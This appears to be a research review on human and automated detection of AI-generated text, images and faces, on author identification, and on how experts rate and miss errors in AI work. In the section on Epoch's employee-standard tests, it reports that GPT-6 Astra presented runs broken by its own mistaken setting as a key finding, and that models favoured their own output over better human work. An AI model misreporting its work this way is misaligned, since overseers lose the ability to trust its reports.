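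The radiologists first ranked the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing what the experiment was about. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only seven of the 17 (41%) had spotted that some images were AI-generated, according to *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026). The 41% is a share of radiologists, not an accuracy rate. With so few people, the share among radiologists in general could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

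Once the radiologists knew there were fakes, they were right about 75% of the images in the ChatGPT set and 70% in the RoentGen set. The two stages measured different things, so comparing 41% with 75% doesn't show how much a warning improves accuracy. But a small experiment in Ramos's review suggests that warnings help. Women in text conversations correctly identified their partner as a person or an AI 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they didn't. Radiologists get no warning in ordinary work, so the seven who noticed unprompted are the better guide to what would happen in a hospital.

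Individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and was unrelated to years of experience, but specialists in bones and joints did significantly better than other radiologists. The clues that the radiologists named most often were that the fake bones were too smooth and their outer layer was too even. This fits the specialists' advantage, since people who look at bones all day know better how irregular real ones are. *When expertise fails* reports that junior dermatologists beat senior ones at spotting an AI-generated picture of a skin disease, but the test included only one such picture, so this is very weak evidence that seniority hurts.

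In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to tell 320 real chest X-rays from 1,280 synthetic ones made with newer image models from OpenAI and Google. The radiologists caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. The fakes were hardest to catch when the model had been given a healthy person's X-ray and told to add the disease. The radiologists caught 34.0% of these, compared with 56.1% of the images made from a written description alone.

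Radiologists caught far fewer fakes in this study than in the earlier one, and better fakes may be only part of the reason. The earlier group may also have been much more willing to call an image fake. Hall quotes the earlier study's lead author as saying that one in five AI images escaped detection. If this refers to the ChatGPT set, those radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy of 75% implies that they also wrongly flagged about 30% of the real X-rays. Those rates give a d' (a measure of the ability to tell fake from real) of about 1.4, against 1.3 for the four radiologists who tested the newer images, so the two groups may have been about equally able to see the difference.

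Experts did worst on laboratory images. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) started with 52 real images from published studies. Some were western blots, in which dark bands indicate how much of a protein a sample contains, and others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The researchers asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse the result in each image without changing anything else. This took five to ten attempts on average and needed no editing skill.

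Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers who knew these kinds of image well, then judged the 52 real pictures and the 52 altered ones. Their mean accuracy was 50.5%. They flagged 38.5% of the altered images and the same share of the real ones, so a flagged image was no more likely to be altered than real.

Luo and colleagues tested only the successful forgeries, so their result is weak evidence about AI images in general. But someone faking a result would also discard the failed attempts, so the selection makes the test more realistic for deliberate fraud.

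The table compares these groups on the same scale. The d' values are rough because they come from average rates, but they separate skill from willingness to say "AI".

| Judges and material | Tested by | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers, academic texts | Fiedler and Döpke | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Urologists, abstracts | Hack and colleagues | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| People who rarely used AI for writing, first batch of articles | Russell and colleagues | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
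| Frequent users of AI for writing, first batch of articles | Russell and colleagues | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | Wang and colleagues | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Peer reviewers, laboratory images | Luo and colleagues | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |

The radiologists were much better than the urologists and the lecturers at telling AI-made items from real ones, even though they caught a smaller share of the fakes. They did better because they seldom called a real image fake, so their judgment that an X-ray was fake was worth taking seriously.

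### Faces and the people who never forget one

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested whether super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are also better at identifying AI-generated ones. They compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers with above-average ability. Each participant judged 200 faces, half of them AI-generated, after the researchers had removed any with obvious flaws. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%, according to *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026).

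Super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure, while the volunteers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved the result, but pooling those of eight volunteers made no difference, because the volunteers had no shared skill to combine.

AI faces tend to be unusually average and symmetrical. Super-recognisers treated these traits as signs of a fake, apparently without realising it, while the volunteers tended to assume that older faces were real. Some people still look for the distorted teeth and melted glasses of earlier AI faces, which the best generators no longer produce. Dunn's colleague Amy Dawel says in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) that playing with popular AI tools gives people false confidence, because the most advanced face generators are more realistic. Frequent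 AI users therefore have an advantage only with the kind of output they have practised on.

Training might help, though the evidence is mixed. *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, from the University of Leeds, reports that untrained super-recognisers correctly identified 41% of fake faces and people with typical ability 31%. A separate group of super-recognisers who received brief training identified 64%. But a hit rate can rise just because training makes people more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* cites earlier evidence of this problem, where training helped people catch deepfakes but not recognise real images as real.

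The general public does slightly better with more varied images than in these face tests. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online game, who were right 62% of the time. Such averages depend on which generators made the images. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 104 adults identified 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from the model FLUX.1-dev.

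### Software that detects AI text

Automated detection has improved much faster than human detection. Companies now sell programs that score a text for signs of AI, and customers must choose the score above which they call a text AI-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one based on RoBERTa. They wanted an independent check because the companies' accuracy claims rest on private data and methods.

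A study summarized by Chicago Booth, a business school, measured how often each detector missed AI text and how often it wrongly flagged human text. According to the summary, all three commercial tools were reasonably good on medium and long passages but less accurate on passages under 50 words. The right threshold for flagging text depends on the consequences of a mistake. A university that might expel a student needs a much lower false alarm rate than a website that hides suspicious restaurant reviews.

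Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors in 2026. It collected 495 passages that bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, or about 10% of the fiction passages. When AI models wrote from a simple request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, the detectors missed at most 1% of the texts.

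AI text was harder to detect when it imitated a particular author. The researchers showed an AI model five passages by the author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram then missed 10% of the AI passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three programs missed between 24% and 29%, and Pangram missed 48% of the passages in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated a scientist. The urologists also failed to tell AI-written scientific prose from human work. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which may give both people and programs fewer clues.

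General-purpose AI models can now do the job of these specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models without web access a single text and asked who had written it. Across 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram flagged none.

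Language models have only recently gained this ability. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 55% at judging who wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 94%. Automated detection also costs less than a human panel. The five human readers earned $2 each per article, so a panel verdict cost at least $10. Pangram charges about 38 cents for a document of average length, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol does the same work for about 3 cents.

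False alarms were more frequent on recent news. Desai and colleagues ran several AI models on 1,000 articles published after the models' release, and the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of these flags may have been correct, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles. If Pangram misclassified an AI-written article as human and another model flagged it, that would count as a false alarm.

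One of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which gave the team free credits. This is a reason to be careful with Pangram's own scores, especially about treating them as the truth. It is less likely to explain the main finding, that customers can get the same results from products that compete with Pangram's. Epoch AI's test also found no false alarms by Pangram, though on far fewer texts.

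Texts that people and AI produced together are still hard to classify, partly because definitions of AI prose differ. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best model in the 860-document sample recognised the AI prose 81% of the time. The test counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, though in the lightest edits from one source the model had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Two detectors can therefore disagree about a lightly polished essay and both be correct by their own definitions.

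### Naming the company and the author

Desai and colleagues also asked which company's model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of those from eight other companies. It attributed nearly everything by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained the model on Claude's outputs, a practice Anthropic has accused the company of. Fable 5.2 almost never named the exact version, and for models released in 2026 it did so for one text in 1,792.

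The models could often identify who wrote a human-written text. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Fable 5.2 was given no writing samples or list of names, whereas van Halteren's program needed known samples of each candidate's writing and Juola's comparison could only choose among the novelists he gave it.

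Identifying an author depends only partly on style. Given five keywords about each of 34 new research papers, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, could name an author of 12% of them by suggesting people who worked on the topic. It reached 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and asked to name the author. Reviewers who cited their own work were particularly easy to identify.

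Fable 5.2 rarely identified little-known writers. It named the writer of every story when that person had more than 10,000 ratings on the book website Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories when the writer had no profile there. On the discussion site Reddit, it identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing there before. It would therefore be little help to police with an anonymous threat from someone who has never published anything, but it is more likely to identify a well-known researcher who writes a harsh anonymous review.

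Fable 5.2's confidence was also more useful than that of most human judges. On public texts, its average confidence was 17% and it was right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. When its confidence was 25% or more, it gave the right name 87% of the time. The urologists' confidence ratings didn't help identify which of their answers were right.

### An accusation against a prizewinner

In May 2026, people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was cleared of misconduct, but only after the accusation had brought their honesty into public question.

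Desai and colleagues, who recount the case, think *Granta* was not naive, "but just a few months early". Their results support using a model as a detector in November, but the magazine had to use an older version of Claude in May. The results don't make the original suspicion any more reasonable. The experiments suggest that ordinary readers are close to guessing and don't realize it.

A writing prize needs an extremely low false alarm rate because it receives so many human-written entries. Suppose 5,000 people enter stories that they wrote themselves. Judges with the German lecturers' false alarm rate would flag about 1,800 of the stories as AI-written. Originality.ai would flag nearly 500 at its rate for fiction in Epoch AI's test. Gemini 4 Carbon would probably flag none at its rate of one false alarm in 9,687, but it would flag 25 at the 0.5% rate it reached on recent news.

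Even these figures may be too optimistic for a story that someone already suspects. Detectors' low false alarm rates come from tests on ordinary human writing, most of which nobody would think to question. An accused story may have attracted suspicion because it contains hedged claims, a stated moral or other features that readers associate with AI. Desai and colleagues found that many of the same features appear in models' explanations of their verdicts. A reader's suspicion and a detector's flag may therefore share a weakness, as Juola's tests can, rather than serve as independent evidence. Researchers would have to test detectors on human-written stories that readers had already mistaken for AI to learn how often a detector wrongly confirms such suspicions. Until then, an accused author's drafts and other provenance records are better evidence than a second opinion on the prose.

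## How experts rate the quality of AI work

The quality of an essay, unlike its human or machine origin, is often not a matter of fact. Researchers who study expert ratings of AI work therefore need another standard for judging those ratings. Some compare an expert's verdict with other experts' verdicts. Others wait to see how the work turns out, or write a rubric, a detailed list of what good work must contain, and mark the work against it.

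Agreement with other experts shows that a judge shares the profession's opinion, but the profession may be wrong, as the three lawyers were when they missed the new deadline. Outcomes are better evidence, but they arrive late and depend on more than quality. A good research proposal can fail because the money ran out, and nobody finds out how the rejected proposals would have done. A rubric makes graders check the same things, but it omits whatever its writers didn't think of. When graders add up the marks, a tidy layout can also make up for a fatal design flaw.

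### Research proposals judged by other researchers

Some AI developers hope that models will take over part of AI safety research. To do so, models would need to tell promising proposals from poor ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability against human researchers' preferences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

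On this scale, 1 meant that a proposal was comparable to typical language model output, and 5 meant that it was comparable to a proposal by a full-time safety researcher. This is odd because it defines quality partly by origin. It could have lowered the scores overall, but it can't have favoured one proposal over another, since the same model wrote them all.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels fell to 49%. Baig and colleagues reached 68% by keeping only the preferences that researchers held with "strong" confidence after discussion. Agreement rose only among strongly confident preferences, from 59% before discussion, and the 68% figure is based on just 65 comparisons.

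The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, chosen at random. The preferred proposal still scored higher 77% of the time. A more common measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

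The 77% applies to pairs chosen because one expert saw a clear difference. For a funder choosing between two proposals of similar quality, the 53% is more relevant.

Neither figure is an accuracy rate. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

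Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. So experts who barely agree may still have some skill. But the formula doesn't hold if the experts share a mistaken belief.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings, and experiments might settle disagreements about what works. But some disagreement would remain even among perfectly informed experts, because no evidence will settle which priorities are right.

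A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The amount of misreading supports this doubt.

The best of the 19 AI models in the test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 matched their preference on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did so on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric for both humans and models included an instruction not to focus on this.

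None of the other models did clearly better than guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders.

### Judgment checked against results

A test built on experts' preferences can't show whether the experts were right. The researchers whose preferences supplied TASTE's labels may have favored some proposals that would have failed, and a model that correctly preferred the alternatives would lose marks. Running the experiments would expose such mistakes, but it wouldn't settle whether a successful result was worth having, which is also part of judging a proposal.

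*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, which it scored against the papers researchers published in those areas in 2026. The agents found the directions that researchers were working on but were much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. What researchers publish also depends on fashion and funding, so the score is partly a measure of conformity. An agent that proposed an excellent experiment nobody thought of running would get no credit for it.

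Results can also show how well experts judge AI's effect on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the evaluation group METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers brought 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

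The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they thought AI had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Outside experts did no better. Economists had forecast that AI would cut task time by 39%, and machine learning researchers had forecast 38%. The measured slowdown is uncertain, ranging from about 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from what the programmers believed. They knew their projects very well, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Kahneman and Klein warned about this lack of feedback, and programming experience doesn't make up for it.

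The slowdown finding is out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that programmers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. By then many participants were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial was probably missing the tasks where AI helped most. The programmers' optimism may therefore have become roughly correct without any improvement in their judgment.

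### Professionals comparing finished work

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations compare whole pieces of work from their own occupation, such as a legal brief or a slide deck. Each expert sees two unlabeled versions, one by a model and one by a human professional, and chooses the better one. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.

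At that level of agreement, one grader's opinion of one report is weak evidence of the report's quality. Over hundreds of comparisons the random errors partly cancel, but they still pull every result towards 50%, which makes the weaker side look better than it is. Suppose the human's work is truly better in 80% of tasks, and graders pick the better version 80% of the time. The model will win 32% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), even though its work is better in only 20% of tasks.

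In the first results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did well when given the brief, the data and the formatting requirements, but less well in occupations that involve working out what a client wants.

The Remote Labor Index, published within weeks of GDPval, produced far worse results for AI. It uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that, at the launch, a panel of 40 judges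 found the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5% of projects.

Part of the difference between "nearly half" and 2.5% must come from the projects, since an animated film is harder to deliver than a memo. A large difference in the judges' skill probably isn't the reason. When so few projects pass, high agreement between judges doesn't show that they are skilled. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, nearly always because both rejected the project. Agreement becomes more informative as the pass rate rises, and the Center for AI Safety says the newest models complete substantially more of the projects.

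### Marking AI like an employee

A grader who compares two versions learns which is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. To judge whether AI work is good enough, Epoch AI's researchers gave models tasks like those its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against a rubric based on the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average.

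The models scored two-thirds, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. They tended to earn their marks on the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

The graders noticed mistakes that a standard benchmark score would not reveal. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but made a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

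Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier attempt by a single Epoch researcher that had the same result. An article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface but had so many style and accuracy problems that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that by November Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in the round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a reason not to let them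 do the grading.

This is probably the most realistic of these tests, but it is also the most specific to one organisation, whose house style and expectations set the standard. The staff were marking a machine's attempt at their own jobs, and may have been stricter than they would be with a new colleague. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but removing tasks that AI can do keeps the average down, so it understates how much of the staff's work models can handle.

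### Better work, a label or polish

Editors might rate an AI-written story above one by a published author because it is better, or because what they were told about its origin swayed them. The story might also be no better but more polished, with fluent sentences, clean formatting and a confident tone. Polish used to be a fair sign of a human writer's effort and competence, but it is a poor guide to the quality of a language model's work, because models write fluently even when the content is weak.

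Researchers can test a label's effect by changing only the label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, did this with passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and with GPT-4's versions of them. Some of the 556 participants saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones. Labels shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whatever they thought a human had written. When the researchers gave 13 AI models the same task, the shift was 34.3 points. Using a model to grade the work therefore doesn't prevent label bias unless the label is hidden from the model too.

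A label can also raise the rating of human work without lowering that of AI work. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) compared persuasive writing by GPT-4 and by professionals. People who didn't know the source preferred the AI's writing. They thought more highly of a text when they learned that a human expert had written it, but learning that AI was involved made no difference. A company might therefore gain little by removing an "AI-generated" notice from its advertising.

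Both experiments used ordinary readers, whose tastes can be quite different from those of trained writers. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writing experts apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 short stories. The experts weren't told who had written them. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and AI models wrote the rest. The *New Yorker* stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the AI stories, depending on the model. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, but the gap was far too large for their disagreement to change the overall result.

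Whether experts prefer human or AI writing can depend on how the model was trained. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked graduate-trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in short excerpts. Expert and lay readers then compared the excerpts without knowing which were AI-generated. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. Lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

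The study's analysis suggests that the reversal happened because the extra training removed habits, such as a high density of clichés, that had counted against the earlier versions. Labels can't explain the reversal, because the excerpts had none. Fluency is not a good explanation either, at least for the experts, who disliked the excerpts produced by prompting alone even though those were fluent.

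But judges can sometimes tell where an excerpt came from even when its label is hidden. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of those from the further-trained models. People who know AI prose well can spot it too, as Russell and colleagues' frequent users did. An expert who recognised a prompted excerpt as AI-written may have marked it down because it was clichéd or because the clichés came from a machine, and a preference alone can't show which. If each judge guessed the origin after rating an excerpt, researchers could check whether the dislike persists among those who thought it was human work.

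GDPval raises the opposite worry, that experts may reward presentation. Claude Opus 4.1, the model that won most often, was particularly strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The graders weren't necessarily wrong, since layout is part of what makes a slide deck good. A test of its influence would put both models' content into the same template and have new graders compare them. Any drop in Claude's lead would show how much its layout had contributed. Whether a client should pay for better layout depends on what the slides are for and whether the graders checked the numbers in them.

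## How often experts miss errors in plausible work

Measuring how often experts miss errors requires knowing where the errors are. The surest way to know is for a researcher to insert the errors into a piece of work, then count how many each expert finds.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their own peer reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) made up a trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. About 200 returned reviews. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who recommended revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

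A larger experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal, also tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers the same three papers over the study period, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

Some reviewers then attended a workshop or worked through a self-taught package, while a control group did neither. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the next paper, and the control group found 2.13. This benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training. The trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%), so they may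 have grown more suspicious without getting better at telling errors from sound work. Testing this would require counting the sound passages each group wrongly criticised, as well as the errors it found.

Later research has added little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of trials up to April 2022, found only one trial that measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. In two other trials, emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods.

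A reviewer who finds few errors can still give good advice. One who sees that a trial assigned its patients unfairly already has a reason to reject it, and may stop looking. More than 60% of the BMJ reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted this error, compared with under 40% of the others. But if the editor asks for a revision instead, the authors will probably fix only the errors a reviewer listed.

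Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but this helps less than it might seem, because reviewers may find the same errors. If three reviewers each have a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of one another, together they will find between five and six of the nine on average. If instead three errors are easy, with a 70% chance that a reviewer finds each, and six are hard, with an 8% chance, each reviewer still finds about 2.6 on average, but the three together find only about four.

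### When the mark or the diagnosis came from an AI

Many experts now receive a verdict from a machine and have to decide whether to change it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong mark already on it. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. In the version where the mark was too low, according to Silicon Canals, four of the five parts had ticks and the work was worth eight, but the mark was five. The teachers could see everything they needed to correct the mark.

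Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the right one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the mark. An average gap of 1 point would become 1.22 points, for example; the figure doesn't mean that 22% of teachers deferred. When the original mark was too generous, it made no measurable difference whether teachers thought an AI or a colleague had given it.

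This bias differs from the one Haverals and Martin found, where readers thought less of a passage labelled as AI-written. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. In the experiment, teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility statistically explained over half of the effect, but the researchers randomised only the labels, not the beliefs, so this explanation is less secure than the effect itself. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology.

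Doctors also accept bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

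These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given faulty advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group did, so the drop among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with faulty advice do worse than doctors with none. Some of the difference between the groups may come from good advice raising the control group's scores.

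Experience gives experts some protection against missing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the results alongside those of *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which tested clinicians with an AI aid for diagnosing autism.

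| Judges | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. In the autism study, clinicians tended to feel more confident with the aid, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with whether the aid was right.

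Deferring to the AI can still be better if the AI is good enough. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images of the ear, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. With the recommendation, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with them in only 13 of those 46 cases. When they accepted a recommendation that contradicted their first opinion, they were right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected one, they were right 31.7% of the time. Professors rejected such recommendations more often than residents did, so the independence that protected the experienced radiologists from bad advice probably led these professors to reject some good advice.

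### Invented citations in accepted papers

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors experts meet in ordinary work. Invented citations are a useful check on this, because they have got through real peer review and anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, with plausible authors and titles.

The best-known audit concerns NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where three to five researchers review each paper. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection, scanned 4,841 papers accepted to the 2025 conference. Its software flags suspicious references, and people then check whether the cited work exists. The company published 100 confirmed invented references from 51 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 papers with invented references, out of 5,290 accepted. By either count, about 1%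 of papers had at least one invented reference.

This is a minimum, since GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented citations and lists only 100. Checks that look up every reference in several databases suggest that roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and the USENIX Security conference had at least two likely invented citations. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another AI conference, hired GPTZero to check submissions after the company found 50 invented citations in papers under review there. That is a reason to scrutinize the company's estimates, but readers can check the published list themselves.

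Conferences on language processing have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three of these conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with an invented citation. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent. At the 2026 conference of the ACL, the field's main society, reviewers noticed many such references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. The final checks on accepted papers then turned up more than 100 others. The share that reviewers caught can't be calculated without the number of papers rejected for this reason.

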